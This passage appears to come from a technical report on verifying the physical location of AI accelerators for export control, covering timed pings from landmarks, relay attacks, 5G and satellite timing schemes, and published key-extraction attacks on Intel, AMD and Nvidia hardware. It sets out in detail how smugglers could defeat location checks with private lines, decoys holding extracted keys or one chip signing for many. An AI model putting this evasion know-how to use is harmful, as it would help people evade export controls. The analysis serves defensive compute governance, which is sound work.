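2. The landmark sends 20 pings and times the replies. The CPU answers each one within a millisecond, using the session key.
3. The landmark keeps the quickest time and concludes that the accelerator is within 150 km.

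The landmark has measured the distance to the CPU, not the accelerator. Brands and Chaum's protocol had the same gap between timing and signature. This attack fits the usual definition of terrorist fraud, because the accelerator's long-term key never leaves Shenzhen and the CPU needs the accelerator's help again once the session key expires. Tamper resistance doesn't prevent the attack, because the owner doesn't need to open the chip.

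The landmark can prevent this by sending a new challenge with every ping and accepting only a reply that the accelerator has signed with its chip-bound key. The CPU in Singapore would then have to wait for the accelerator in Shenzhen to sign each reply. IAPS also wants to stop a CPU from using the accelerator's credentials remotely. Signing every timed reply prevents that too, because getting a signature from a distant accelerator takes too long.

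The same problem would arise if the key were in a separate component. Brass and Aarne suggest storing it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) or something similar. In many computers, the TPM is a chip on the motherboard. If it held the key, the owner could leave the motherboard in Singapore and ship only the accelerator, and every signature would still arrive on time. This is a good reason to keep the key on the accelerator's die, where Petrie says Nvidia puts it.

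IAPS notes that some newer products place the CPU and accelerator together, which limits how far apart they can be. But the owner normally controls the software on the CPU, and that software could still copy a session key to another machine, so the landmark would still need to time the accelerator's signature.

Fleet Intelligence also relies on the host computer. According to Nvidia, the customer installs an open-source program on the server, which collects data from the accelerators and sends it to Nvidia. Supported accelerators sign measurements of their own hardware and software state, and Nvidia's servers check them daily or on demand. Nvidia's introduction to the service doesn't mention a timed location check, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses communication delays, along with other data from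 the server, to assess where chips are.

If Nvidia times replies from the program on the host and checks the accelerator's signature separately, a server in Singapore could pass the location check for an accelerator in Shenzhen. Timing a fresh signature from the accelerator would prevent this. For the H100 and other Hopper chips, however, Nvidia's service offers monitoring but no attestation, so it has no signature to time.

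## Since 2024: how far away a relayed chip can be without being noticed

In the Singapore example, the chip signed instantly and the network had no jitter. Real replies take longer, by varying amounts, so the landmark's acceptance threshold has to be high enough to accept an honest chip even when its reply is slow. When signing and the network are faster than that, the owner of a diverted chip can use the spare time to relay messages.

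The spare time is the timing slack, and the hideable distance is the length of the longest relay whose added delay fits inside it. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, give the formula:

hideable distance = signal speed in fibre × timing slack ÷ 2

Suppose the fastest honest reply takes 4 milliseconds and the landmark accepts replies that take up to 7. The 3 milliseconds of slack are enough for a signal to travel 300 km through fibre and back, so the relay can be 300 km long. Each millisecond of slack allows about 100 km of relay over fibre, or 150 km if the owner has a link that carries signals at the speed of light in a vacuum.

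The result is an estimate based on the fastest reply measured so far, which the owner may be able to beat. If honest replies come from a data centre across town and spend a millisecond in local routers, an owner who puts a server in the landmark's own building avoids that millisecond and can keep the chip another 100 km away. It is safer to measure slack from the fastest reply that a chip right beside the landmark could give.

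The slack a regulator can tolerate depends on how far the landmark is from the nearest restricted territory. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, so a regulator using a landmark there can allow about 13 milliseconds, even if the relay signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Brass and Aarne put Seoul about 600 km from Qingdao, which leaves 4 milliseconds, and Gdansk about 100 km from Kaliningrad, which leaves 0.7 milliseconds.

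### What slows an honest reply

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, because it follows commercial arrangements between networks. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that might go through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average. This was slightly longer than a round trip between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

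Messages also queue at busy routers. At the chip's end, they pass through the server's network card, operating system and drivers before reaching the accelerator, and each adds a variable delay.

A delay creates no slack if it is always the same and the owner can't shorten it, because it adds the same amount to the threshold and to the fastest honest reply. Queues do create slack, because they are sometimes empty. IAPS would reduce this slack by keeping only the quickest of its 20 or so measurements, since at least one message will probably meet little traffic. The landmark can then set a lower threshold than if it had to accept every reply. Repeating the measurement doesn't help with a detour that every message takes, which still creates slack because an owner with a private line can avoid it.

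### How long a signature takes

Ordinary attestation on current Nvidia chips is too slow and irregular for a timed location check. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports 100 attestations of a server with an Nvidia H200, which took 1.16 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds. The software that checked the server's evidence ran on the same machine, so none of this was network delay. A variation of 31 milliseconds corresponds to 3,100 km of fibre, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen.

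The H200's signature accounts for only part of that time, because the test also included a signed report from the CPU and the verifier's checks on all the evidence. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an Nvidia attestation report contains 64 records of the chip's firmware and configuration, and the verifier compares each with a list of approved values. The full procedure can take even longer the first time a customer runs it. The cloud provider io.net tells customers in its *Confidential compute attestation guide* to expect 45 to 60 seconds, because the software has to download reference files.

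A location check needs only a signature on one random number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that chipmakers could add a secure, automated check through a firmware update. Such an update could include a command that only signs the number. Timings from other security hardware are a rough guide, but they vary so widely that a chipmaker that wanted a timed check would have to design for speed. In *ExclaveFL* (2024), a virtual machine got a signed report from the security processor in an AMD server chip in under 7 milliseconds. In *TPM-Attest* (2026), a signed report from a TPM built into an Intel processor took 2.1 seconds, with a standard deviation of 110 milliseconds.

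It would also have to stop the owner from speeding up the signature. If signing always takes 7 milliseconds, the landmark can allow for that. But an owner who cuts that time by a fifth, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, saves 1.4 milliseconds, which is enough to hide a 140 km relay. With a 1.16-second attestation, saving only 1% would hide 1,160 km.

### Answering first and signing later

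A designer could avoid this problem by timing something quicker than a signature. The landmark could send a random number and time a simple reply, and the chip could sign a record of the exchange afterwards. Brands and Chaum's protocol works this way, but its weakness would apply here too. An owner who knew the temporary secrets used to produce the quick reply could give them to a server near the landmark, then get the signature from the distant chip, since the signature would not be timed.

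Firmware can prevent this by making the security processor itself generate the temporary secrets, keep them in its own memory and answer the timed challenge. The processor must also not sign a record of any exchange it didn't take part in. The owner then has nothing to give the server, and a quick reply identifies the chip as reliably as a signature would. If the firmware breaks any of these rules, the landmark may be timing another machine.

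Nvidia's design offers some protection against altered firmware. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the chip derives its attestation key from measurements of specific firmware and a secret fused into the hardware. If the owner changed that firmware, the chip should derive a different key, and the landmark would reject its signatures. The owner could still exploit a bug in the approved version, since doing so need not change the measurements.

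IAPS's plan builds on *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which adds signatures and hash functions to ordinary pings. *BFT-PoLoc* was meant to prove the location of an internet address, which in an AI server normally belongs to the host, not the accelerator.

Rajaraman and colleagues time a quick reply from the chip itself. The chip and the verifier first agree on a session key, and each signs its part of that exchange with its long-term key. The chip then encrypts and authenticates each timed reply with the session key, which takes about 10 microseconds. Even if the owner could eliminate that delay, the time saved would hide only 1 km of relay. The scheme is safe as long as the session key stays inside the chip's package.

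### Tokyo, Osaka and Shanghai

Brass and Aarne's example also shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It has a landmark in Osaka, an honest chip in Tokyo and a diverted chip 1,360 km away in Shanghai. Their figures are average ping times between data centres, so they include delays from real routes and queues but not the time taken for signing.

| Path to the Osaka landmark | One way | Round trip |
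|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, ordinary internet | 4.665 ms | 9.3 ms |
| Shanghai, ordinary internet | 24.24 ms | 48.5 ms |
| Shanghai, straight fibre | 6.8 ms | 13.6 ms |
| Shanghai, via a satellite 550 km up | 6.0 ms | 12.0 ms |
| Shanghai, straight line at vacuum speed | 4.5 ms | 9.1 ms |

The last three rows are calculated minimums for a relay whose equipment adds no delay. The satellite row assumes a single satellite above the midpoint of the route.

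A threshold of 40 milliseconds could miss a chip in Shanghai, because an owner with a good private line could reply from there in 14 or 15 milliseconds. The measured time of 48.5 milliseconds reflects the slow public internet route, so the chip would fail the check if its new owner used that route. The chip in Tokyo passes easily.

With a limit of 11 milliseconds, the landmark would still accept an average reply from Tokyo and would reject both the fibre and the satellite relay. To get under that limit from Shanghai, the owner would need a nearly straight link that carries signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum. Microwave towers can provide such a link on land, but this route crosses the East China Sea.

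To rule out Shanghai by physics alone, a landmark would have to reject any reply slower than 9.1 milliseconds. That would also exclude the average reply from Tokyo, which is only about 400 km away. Brass and Aarne applied the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum to real ping times and estimated that honest chips might fail it more than half the time.

A strip of Jilin province, where China meets Russia and North Korea, is closer to Osaka than Shanghai is, at about 960 km. Ruling it out requires a threshold of 9.6 milliseconds if the relay uses fibre, or 6.4 if it uses a vacuum-speed link. An average reply from the chip in Tokyo would meet the 9.6-millisecond threshold by only 0.3 milliseconds, not counting the time the chip takes to sign it. The chip cannot meet the 6.4-millisecond threshold on the measured route.

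A landmark in Tokyo would be much better. It would be about 1,080 km from the same strip of Jilin, so the time limit for replies could be 7.2 milliseconds even if signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Tokyo with a good connection could reply in one or two milliseconds. Brass and Aarne recommend placing landmarks in data centres with direct fibre connections and as few routers as possible, which also reduces the time an owner could save with a private line.

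The distance from the landmark to the restricted territory determines the threshold. The online article *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* describes a rule that uses the distance from the chip to the border instead. For the chip in Tokyo and the landmark in Osaka, this rule would allow 7.2 milliseconds, but a vacuum-speed relay from Jilin could reply in 6.4 milliseconds.

### Renting a faster line

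Dark fibre lets an owner get much closer to the 13.6 milliseconds in the table. Brass and Aarne estimate that one strand costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, so the route from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost about $7,800 to $117,000 a month. At the same rates, a line from Shanghai to Osaka would cost about $85,000 to $1.3 million a month, though an undersea route might well cost more.

A strand would be far too expensive for one chip, but thousands of chips could share it because a reply needs only about a hundred bytes. Split among 10,000 chips, the cost would be roughly $8 to $130 per chip per month, which is small compared with a chip's price of tens of thousands of dollars. A company that already leases a line for other business could add the replies at almost no extra cost.

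Much of the research on locating computers by delay assumes that no private network much better than the internet connects the sites. Brass and Aarne quote a 2013 paper by Gondree and Peterson that states this assumption, and they say other papers make it without mentioning it. IAPS's plan is also vulnerable to such a network. Its landmarks would ping each other to measure how far a message can travel in a given time, and a curve covering about 95% of the results would set the maximum distance. A private line could be faster than nearly all the connections behind that curve, so the landmark would underestimate how far away the chip could be. A limit based on the speed of light does not have this problem.

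IAPS replies that attacks with dark fibre or satellite links require significant resources and specialised knowledge, and risk detection. Brass and Aarne suggest looking for them with traceroute, a tool that lists the routers along a message's path, and with the records of internet providers and exchange points. These methods should catch a careless owner, but a careful one would end the private line at a server near the landmark and have that server answer as if it were the chip's host. Traceroute would then show a short, ordinary path ending at the server.

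The company that leased out the line would still have a record of it. A regulator could ask why a small firm in Osaka was renting capacity to Shanghai, but there might be an innocent reason, as there often would be for a large firm. Visiting the building where the chip is supposed to be would provide stronger evidence. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends a central ping-based system backed by physical inspections as the most robust and feasible approach, but warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

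### A radio inside the chip package

Rajaraman and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, try to reduce the slack by bypassing the host computer and the public internet. In their design, called 5G CATS, the manufacturer puts the AI chip in the same package as a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and a lock that can stop the chip from computing. A licensed carrier runs a separate private 5G cell for each approved data centre, and the chip answers the verifier through that cell's base station.

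1. At a random time, the verifier sends the chip a nonce through the base station.
2. The chip replies with a packet number, its identity and the identity of the cell it is using, all sealed with the session key.
3. The verifier checks the seal, the packet number and the round-trip time. It also checks that the carrier's own records show the chip connected to that cell.
4. If everything is in order, the verifier sends the chip a signed permission to keep computing for a short period.

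The carrier's records matter because an owner in Shenzhen could set up a fake base station that broadcasts the identity of a cell in Singapore. A chip working as designed would report that false identity, but the carrier would have no record of the chip at the real cell. To create such a record, the owner would have to relay the chip's traffic to the real base station, which the timing check is meant to catch.

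An ordinary 5G connection would be useless for detecting a relay by timing replies. In the version that Rajaraman and colleagues simulated, a device can send data only once every 10 milliseconds, and a reply that is ready early has to wait for the next slot. A reply that a relay delays by a few milliseconds can therefore often still catch the same slot. In the simulation, a 750 km relay added less than 1 millisecond to the median round trip, although the signal spent 7.5 milliseconds in the extra fibre.

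5G CATS instead uses a low-latency service designed for jobs such as remote surgery and factory control, with a sending slot every 1.25 milliseconds. The researchers simulated 1,000 rounds in each of 20 cells and set the acceptance threshold so that 99.9% of honest replies would pass.

| | Default 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Median honest reply | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
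| Acceptance threshold | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Timing slack | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Hideable distance | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Verifier rejects every relayed reply from | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The last two rows seem inconsistent for default 5G because the hideable distance assumes that the relayed reply is otherwise as fast as the fastest honest one, and only two of the 20,000 honest replies were anywhere near that fast. A typical reply takes 40 milliseconds, and a 2,000 km relay adds 20, which puts it over the limit. Ignoring the fastest 1% of replies reduces the slack on default 5G to 29.15 milliseconds but hardly changes it on 5G CATS.

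Even with 5G CATS, a relay near the hideable distance rarely works. The verifier rejected 1% of replies at 50 km, 27% at 150 km and 99% at 250 km, so a single round will rarely detect a 50 km relay.

All these distances assume the relay runs over fibre. A relay whose signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum could be 50% longer, so a chip could be hidden up to 390 km away instead of 260 km. That limit would still be ample in Singapore, but not in Gdansk.

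The hideable distance depends heavily on the length of the radio slots. It is 973 km with slots of 1 millisecond, 499 km with half-millisecond slots, 260 km with the quarter-millisecond slots used in the main test, and 165 km with slots of an eighth of a millisecond. For the shortest slots, the researchers moved the chip closer to the base station. The carrier chooses the slot length, and neither the chip nor the verifier can make up for a bad choice.

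By contrast, putting the verifier 1,000 km from the cell's core network raised the threshold to 15.95 milliseconds but left the slack almost unchanged, at 2.62 milliseconds. This placement works only if the owner can't reduce the delay on that connection, but the paper's threat model lets the attacker control the link behind the base station. An attacker who replaced 1,000 km of fibre with a vacuum-speed link would save about 3.3 milliseconds, which is more than the slack.

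IAPS keeps the quickest of 20 replies, which could reduce the hideable distance further. In the simulated cell, half of honest replies arrived within 3.92 milliseconds. If a chip had to meet that limit only once in 20 rounds, an honest one would fail about once in a million tries. The slack would be 0.81 milliseconds, enough to hide about 80 km. But that failure rate holds only if the delays are independent, and on a congested network one slow reply tends to follow another.

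### Why one late reply must not disable a chip

5G CATS builds on PowerCATS, an earlier system that times signals sent over power lines. PowerCATS permanently disables a chip that fails the check by erasing a key the chip needs to start up. Even if the threshold accepts 99.9% of honest replies, an honest chip has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Applied to the simulated replies in 5G CATS, this rule permanently disabled 11 of 20 honest chips on the low-latency network and 9 of 20 on default 5G.

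5G CATS uses short leases instead. Each time the chip passes a round, it gets permission to compute until a stated time. If it misses a round, the lease may expire, but the chip starts again as soon as it passes another. In the replay, no honest chip stopped for more than one round. Cutting off the radio doesn't help the owner, because the chip stops when its last lease expires.

A chip 50 km outside the approved area would still pass 99% of its rounds, so leases alone would barely inconvenience its owner. The verifier therefore also flags any chip that has missed nine or more of its last 1,000 rounds. An honest chip misses about one round in 1,000 on average, so it has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing nine or more. At one round a minute, 1,000 rounds take just under 17 hours, so a regulator checking a million chips would get about one false alarm in that time. This again assumes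 that misses are independent.

The count catches relays much shorter than the hideable distance. It flagged all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay, after a median of 374 rounds, and all 20 behind a 300 km relay within nine rounds. At 50 km it flagged only 14 of 20, because a relay that long causes 9.5 misses per 1,000 rounds, barely above the limit. The researchers set and tested the thresholds on the same simulated rounds, and 20 chips are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

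They also compare how far the verifier can be from an honest chip and still distinguish it from one 3,000 km away. They assume the attacker has an ideal link at the speed of light in a vacuum, which returns a reply in 20 milliseconds. The limit is 1,410 km for 5G CATS and between 291 and 619 km for PowerCATS, depending on the settings. Default 5G fails at any distance because its 56-millisecond threshold is far longer than the attacker's reply time.

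The comparison with PowerCATS is rough because the published PowerCATS figures come from a formula that assumes no queues, while those for 5G CATS come from a simulation that includes the radio network's scheduling. Real power lines also have electrical noise, and their behaviour changes as other equipment switches on and off, so PowerCATS might do worse in practice.

5G CATS might too. Each simulated cell served one chip, 300 metres from the base station with a clear line of sight and no other traffic. A real data centre could have thousands of chips behind metal racks. But the simulator also lacked two features of the low-latency service that should make replies faster, so the researchers don't claim their figures are either too optimistic or too pessimistic. They did not simulate the check against the carrier's records.

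They also leave open how the verifier should measure normal reply times in each cell without interference from the owner. An owner who slowed the chip's replies during that measurement would raise the threshold, and each extra millisecond would hide another 100 km of relay.

Deploying the system would be much harder than updating firmware. Existing accelerators don't have a 5G radio in the package, and public networks almost always run default 5G rather than the low-latency service, which exists mainly in private industrial networks and a few pilots. The design also assumes that nobody can open the package and extract its secrets.

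### Timing a chip from orbit

A satellite could offer another short path. Radio signals to and from orbit travel at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so an owner can't use a better cable to send signals faster. O'Gara and colleagues list satellite networks as one way to measure delays to AI chips.

In *LEO-Range*, Coppola, Mumtaz and colleagues (2025) designed a signal for measuring the distance between a device on the ground and a satellite less than 2,000 km up. The satellite and the device share a secret key, which they use to generate radio symbols that nobody else can predict. An attacker who tries to make a signal arrive early has to start sending before knowing the real symbol, and the receiver looks for the resulting errors. With a clear line of sight, the attacker has less than a one in a million chance of shortening the measured distance by more than 117 metres in a single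 measurement.

Those 117 metres can correspond to a larger error on the ground. If the satellite is at an altitude of 550 km, a device about 11 km from the point directly below it is only 117 metres farther from the satellite than a device at that point. Timing slack in the chip has a bigger effect, because one millisecond would let the signal travel an extra 150 km each way, and the chip could then be more than 400 km from the point below the satellite. Measurements from several satellites, or from satellites and ground stations together, would narrow the area where the chip could be.

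Coppola and colleagues tested their prototype with laboratory equipment that imitates a satellite link. When an obstacle blocked the direct path, they had to tolerate a larger error or reject more legitimate measurements. An AI chip in a data centre would have no view of the sky, so it would need an antenna on the roof, and its cable would add delay.

They also assume that the device on the ground is honest and only a third party cheats. As with mafia fraud, this assumption would fit a diverted chip whose owner can't read its key or change how it replies. The part that answers the satellite would have to be inside the protected package. If it were in a separate box on the roof, the satellite would measure the distance to the box, and the owner could leave the box in Singapore and take the chip to Shenzhen.

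It would be simpler for a chip to receive signed signals from navigation satellites, such as Europe's Galileo, and report its position. IAPS suggests this for data centres near borders, where the owners would install antennas. A signature prevents the owner from forging a signal, but not from relaying a genuine one. Coppola and colleagues point out that signatures don't fully prevent false positions, because the signals travel only one way and so there is no reply to time.

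## Since 2025: extracted keys and devices that answer in a chip's place

Suppose the company that moved its accelerator from Singapore to Shenzhen has extracted the chip-bound key and copied it to a cheap computer in the same building as the landmark. That computer can answer every challenge with a valid signature within a millisecond.

Lowering the acceptance threshold can't exclude this decoy. An ordinary computer can sign at least as fast as a chip's security processor, so a lower threshold would shut out honest chips first. If the landmark requires a certain delay, the decoy can wait before it replies. Extra landmarks don't help either, because all their circles overlap in Singapore, where the decoy is. One decoy can also stand in for a whole fleet, since the keys of 10,000 chips, at 48 bytes each, would take up only about half a megabyte.

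A regulator can't rely on catching copied keys by looking for one key that answers from two places. Mobile networks can spot cloned phones this way because a phone is useless unless it connects, but an accelerator can train a model without ever contacting a landmark. The owner controls the chip's network connection and can stop it from replying, so the landmark receives replies only from the decoy and finds no duplicate. Numbering the replies wouldn't help, since the decoy can keep count. Leases like those Rajaraman and colleagues propose would also fail if the owner had all the chip's secrets, because the decoy could collect each permission to compute and forward it to the chip in Shenzhen.

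A careless owner might still leave traces. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the software that checks an Nvidia attestation report queries an online Nvidia service to see whether the chip's certificates are still valid. If a customer in Shenzhen ran this check on the diverted chip, Nvidia could receive a query about it from China. A careful owner would avoid this by not offering customers attestation.

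### Where Nvidia keeps its keys

Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the main security issue for location checks of this kind is protecting the chip's private key. Nvidia fuses a unique identity key into the silicon of each data-centre GPU during manufacture.

In the Nvidia white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say the design is meant to stop software attacks and "basic physical attacks", but they treat "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Their example of a basic attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker inserts into a connection to read the data passing through it. Nvidia defends against this by encrypting everything that enters or leaves the GPU and varying the encryption with each message, so the same data never looks the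 same twice. The GPU's own memory is also inside the chip package, so there is no socket where an attacker could insert a board.

The white paper doesn't say exactly what separates basic attacks from sophisticated ones. Tee and Happel suggest that an attacker could extract keys with focused ion beams or laser scanning microscopes, laboratory instruments that can alter or observe individual circuits. They cite research on other chips and do not report trying this on an Nvidia GPU. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an extraction of an Nvidia GPU's attestation key. That is only weak evidence that the keys are safe, because a smuggler or intelligence agency that had extracted one would have no reason to announce it.

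Nvidia designed these protections for cloud computing, where a customer rents a GPU and doesn't want the operator to see their data. A cloud operator that took its GPUs apart would risk its business, but the owner of a diverted chip has already broken the law and has less to lose.

### Attacks on server processors

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from server processors. Intel and AMD sell processors with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read. In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these environments, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three place an interposer between the processor and its main memory.

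The memory is encrypted, but in a way that Nertney and Mandakolathur call unacceptable for the GPU's connections. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data stored at the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and may be able to work out a secret from the pattern. Intel's older processors for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued the feature, partly because it was slow.

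The equipment turned out to be much cheaper than experts had thought. Earlier work put the cost of reading the memory connection at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and used it to sign forged reports. WireTap, which worked on an older type of memory, also cost about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers got the key in less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The Battering RAM board costs less than 50 euros, and KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work, says an attacker can use it without leaving a trace.

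None of this equipment extracted a key from a GPU. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as defeating the protections of all three chipmakers, including Nvidia, but for Nvidia's system, Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. Customers would have believed that their work was running on a protected GPU when it had no protection.

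| Target | What researchers obtained | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processors (WireTap, TEE.fail) | The processor's attestation key | Forge reports |
| AMD Zen 5 processors (TEE.fail) | Signing keys of a program in a protected virtual machine | Sign as that program |
| Intel and AMD processors (Battering RAM) | Protected data in memory | Read secrets |
| Nvidia GPUs (TEE.fail) | A genuine report from another computer's GPU | Pass that GPU off as their own |

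Whether a report is forged or borrowed matters for a location check. An attacker who has the key can sign any challenge anywhere without the chip, but one who borrows reports still needs a genuine GPU to sign each one, and the signature identifies that GPU. Borrowing worked for Chuang and colleagues because the software they attacked accepted a genuine Nvidia GPU without checking that it was in the right computer. A landmark that looks up each chip's public key would detect that the wrong GPU had signed. If the right GPU signed from Shenzhen, its reply would arrive late.

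The processor results directly affect any location check that relies on the server's CPU. After TEE.fail, it would be a mistake to assume, for instance, that the owner can't copy a session key for timed replies kept in the CPU's trusted environment. Intel has said it cannot fix the memory encryption in its current processors with an update, and both Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their products are meant to prevent.

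Some operators of trusted execution environments have responded by checking that the processors are in a secure data centre, or by accepting only listed processors known to be in one. This makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether an attacker could have had physical access to the machine. It would be circular as protection for a location check if the evidence of location were a signature from the key that the attacker might have copied.

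### An extraction without opening the machine

A physical attack has to be repeated on every machine, but a software attack may not need special equipment. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret of AMD's Milan server processors using software alone. With it, they could forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions not installed.

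Each Milan processor has its own secret, so extracting one does not reveal the others. But the processors share design flaws, so an attacker who has worked out the method can use it on other machines of the same generation. Shen and Qin told AMD before publishing, and then released working code. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes that AMD has patched the flaw they used to gain access. However, Shen and Qin's attacker can put older firmware back on the machine, which the owner of a diverted chip could also try.

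This attack shows why giving each chip its own key isn't enough to make extraction expensive on a large scale, though it isn't direct evidence of how well Nvidia protects its keys.

### What a key is worth

AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. That is about $37,500 per chip. Whether extraction pays depends on how many chips share the cost of developing the method, and on how many survive it:

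cost per chip = development cost ÷ number of chips + laboratory work + chance of ruining the chip × value of the chip

Nobody outside the laboratories that might attempt key extraction knows what it really costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a method costs $10 million to develop and $2,000 of work per chip to apply. A software method would cost as much to develop but almost nothing to apply.

| Case | Development, per chip | Laboratory work | Expected loss from ruined chips | Total per chip |
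|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips, 10% ruined | $100,000 | $2,000 | $3,750 | $105,750 |
| 8,000 chips, 10% ruined | $1,250 | $2,000 | $3,750 | $7,000 |
| 8,000 chips, all ruined | $1,250 | $2,000 | $37,500 | $40,750 |
| 8,000 chips, software method | $1,250 | about $0 | about $0 | $1,250 |

Extracting a chip's key would be pointless if it always destroyed the chip, as the owner could then only show that a broken chip was in Singapore. The memory interposers used on server processors don't destroy the processor, because it has to keep running during the attack. Laboratory work on the silicon itself is riskier, since the attacker may have to remove the chip's cooling and open its package. Destroying a few chips could still be worthwhile if it revealed a flaw or secret that the other chips share.

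There is a fairly strong case that small smuggling operations won't try to extract keys. They would need rare skills and instruments, and they would have to work on each chip separately without breaking it. A shell company that expects to exist for a year is unlikely to build a laboratory for this. It would be easier to rent a private line if the threshold is loose, set out replica servers for the inspector, or buy older chips that have no location check.

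A state could spread the same costs over hundreds of thousands of chips, and it might want the computing power even at a loss. Scher and Thiergart assume the adversaries are well-resourced states and warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against them. The skills also exist in China, where most of the diverted chips would go. Shen and Qin, who disclosed their findings responsibly, both work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software.

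A state could also do the difficult research and give smugglers the results. If it found a software flaw like the one in Milan, it could give them a tool that needed no laboratory. A regulator should therefore worry more about flaws shared by a whole generation of chips than about somebody opening chips one at a time.

Secrets held by the manufacturer could be even more valuable. Nvidia uses its root key to certify intermediate keys, and uses one of those to certify each GPU. A thief who stole an intermediate key could certify GPUs that don't exist. This would fool a verifier that only checks whether a GPU is genuine, but not a landmark with a registry of every chip's public key, because the fake GPUs' keys would not be in it. A stolen list of the chips' own secrets would defeat the registry too, so the manufacturer shouldn't keep such a list. A stolen firmware-signing key might be nearly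 as bad, since it could let owners run their own code on the security processor to search for the secrets.

### Revoking a stolen key

Once a regulator knows that someone has copied a key, it can revoke the key, and landmarks will then reject its signatures. But copying is hard to detect, because the decoy answers every challenge promptly and the chip's record stays perfect. The regulator may learn of the copying only if an informant reports it, an inspector finds the chip missing or someone uses the key carelessly.

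Changing the key regularly would limit the damage from a theft that nobody has noticed. AMD's processors do this with firmware updates. The processor starts from a root secret and hashes it repeatedly to get a signing key for each firmware version, using fewer hashes for newer versions. Someone who steals the secret for version 5 can hash it to get those for versions 4 and 3, but can't get the one for version 6 because hashing is practically impossible to reverse. If AMD releases version 6 and verifiers stop accepting anything older, the stolen secret becomes useless.

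Shen and Qin defeated this arrangement by extracting the root secret, from which an attacker can calculate the key for every version, past or future. Nvidia's attestation key also depends on the firmware, so an update to the relevant firmware should produce a new key. This would help against a thief who had copied only the attestation key, but not against one who had obtained the secret fused into the chip.

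Suppose researchers then announce a flaw that exposes the keys of every chip in a generation. The regulator must either revoke them all, leaving thousands of honest owners unable to prove where their chips are, or accept signatures that might come from decoys. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes a similar dilemma at CyberLink, whose PowerDVD software used Intel's trusted execution environment to prevent people from copying Blu-ray discs. CyberLink would have lost many customers if it had refused to play discs on computers with outdated, untrusted firmware. It accepted those computers, and the researchers used one to work out how the copy protection operated.

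A regulator has more freedom than a company selling film software, because it can send inspectors to owners whose keys it no longer trusts. But inspecting every chip of one generation at once would take a great many inspectors, and owners of diverted chips would have time to prepare.

Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight warns in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that someone who extracted the identifiers from a decommissioned chip could in theory pass off another CPU or GPU as that chip. The registry should therefore retire a chip's key when its owner scraps it, preferably after someone has confirmed that the chip was destroyed.

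### One chip that signs for a thousand

An owner may not need to extract a key if the landmark can't identify which chip signed. With individual keys, a genuine chip in Singapore can only sign as itself, even if its owner wants to help. But a chipmaker might avoid individual keys because they let whoever runs the landmarks track each chip. A company may not want a foreign government to know how many accelerators it has in each city and when it moves them.

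The crudest alternative is a group key, where every chip in a batch holds the same secret. A valid answer then shows the landmark only that some chip from the batch responded, but extracting the key from one chip exposes the whole batch. With anonymous attestation, each chip has its own secret, and its signature proves that the secret belongs to an approved group without showing which member signed. Intel long used a scheme of this kind for its trusted execution environments.

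Both methods allow a new form of distance hijacking, in which a distant prover passes by exploiting an honest one near the landmark. Suppose a company registers 1,001 chips in Singapore, moves 1,000 of them to Shenzhen and keeps one. Its server sends all the landmark's challenges to the remaining chip, which signs each one normally. The landmark receives 1,001 valid signatures on time, and nothing in them shows that they all came from the same chip. The company might not need to keep a chip at all, because it could rent a GPU from a cloud provider in Singapore if the provider let customers request signatures from the chip.

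The landmark could send all its challenges at once. If each signature takes 2 milliseconds and the threshold is 10 milliseconds, one chip can sign at most five challenges in time. The landmark could then count the chips without identifying them. However, every honest chip would have to be on and free to answer at the same moment, and the burst of replies could cause queues that force the landmark to allow more time.

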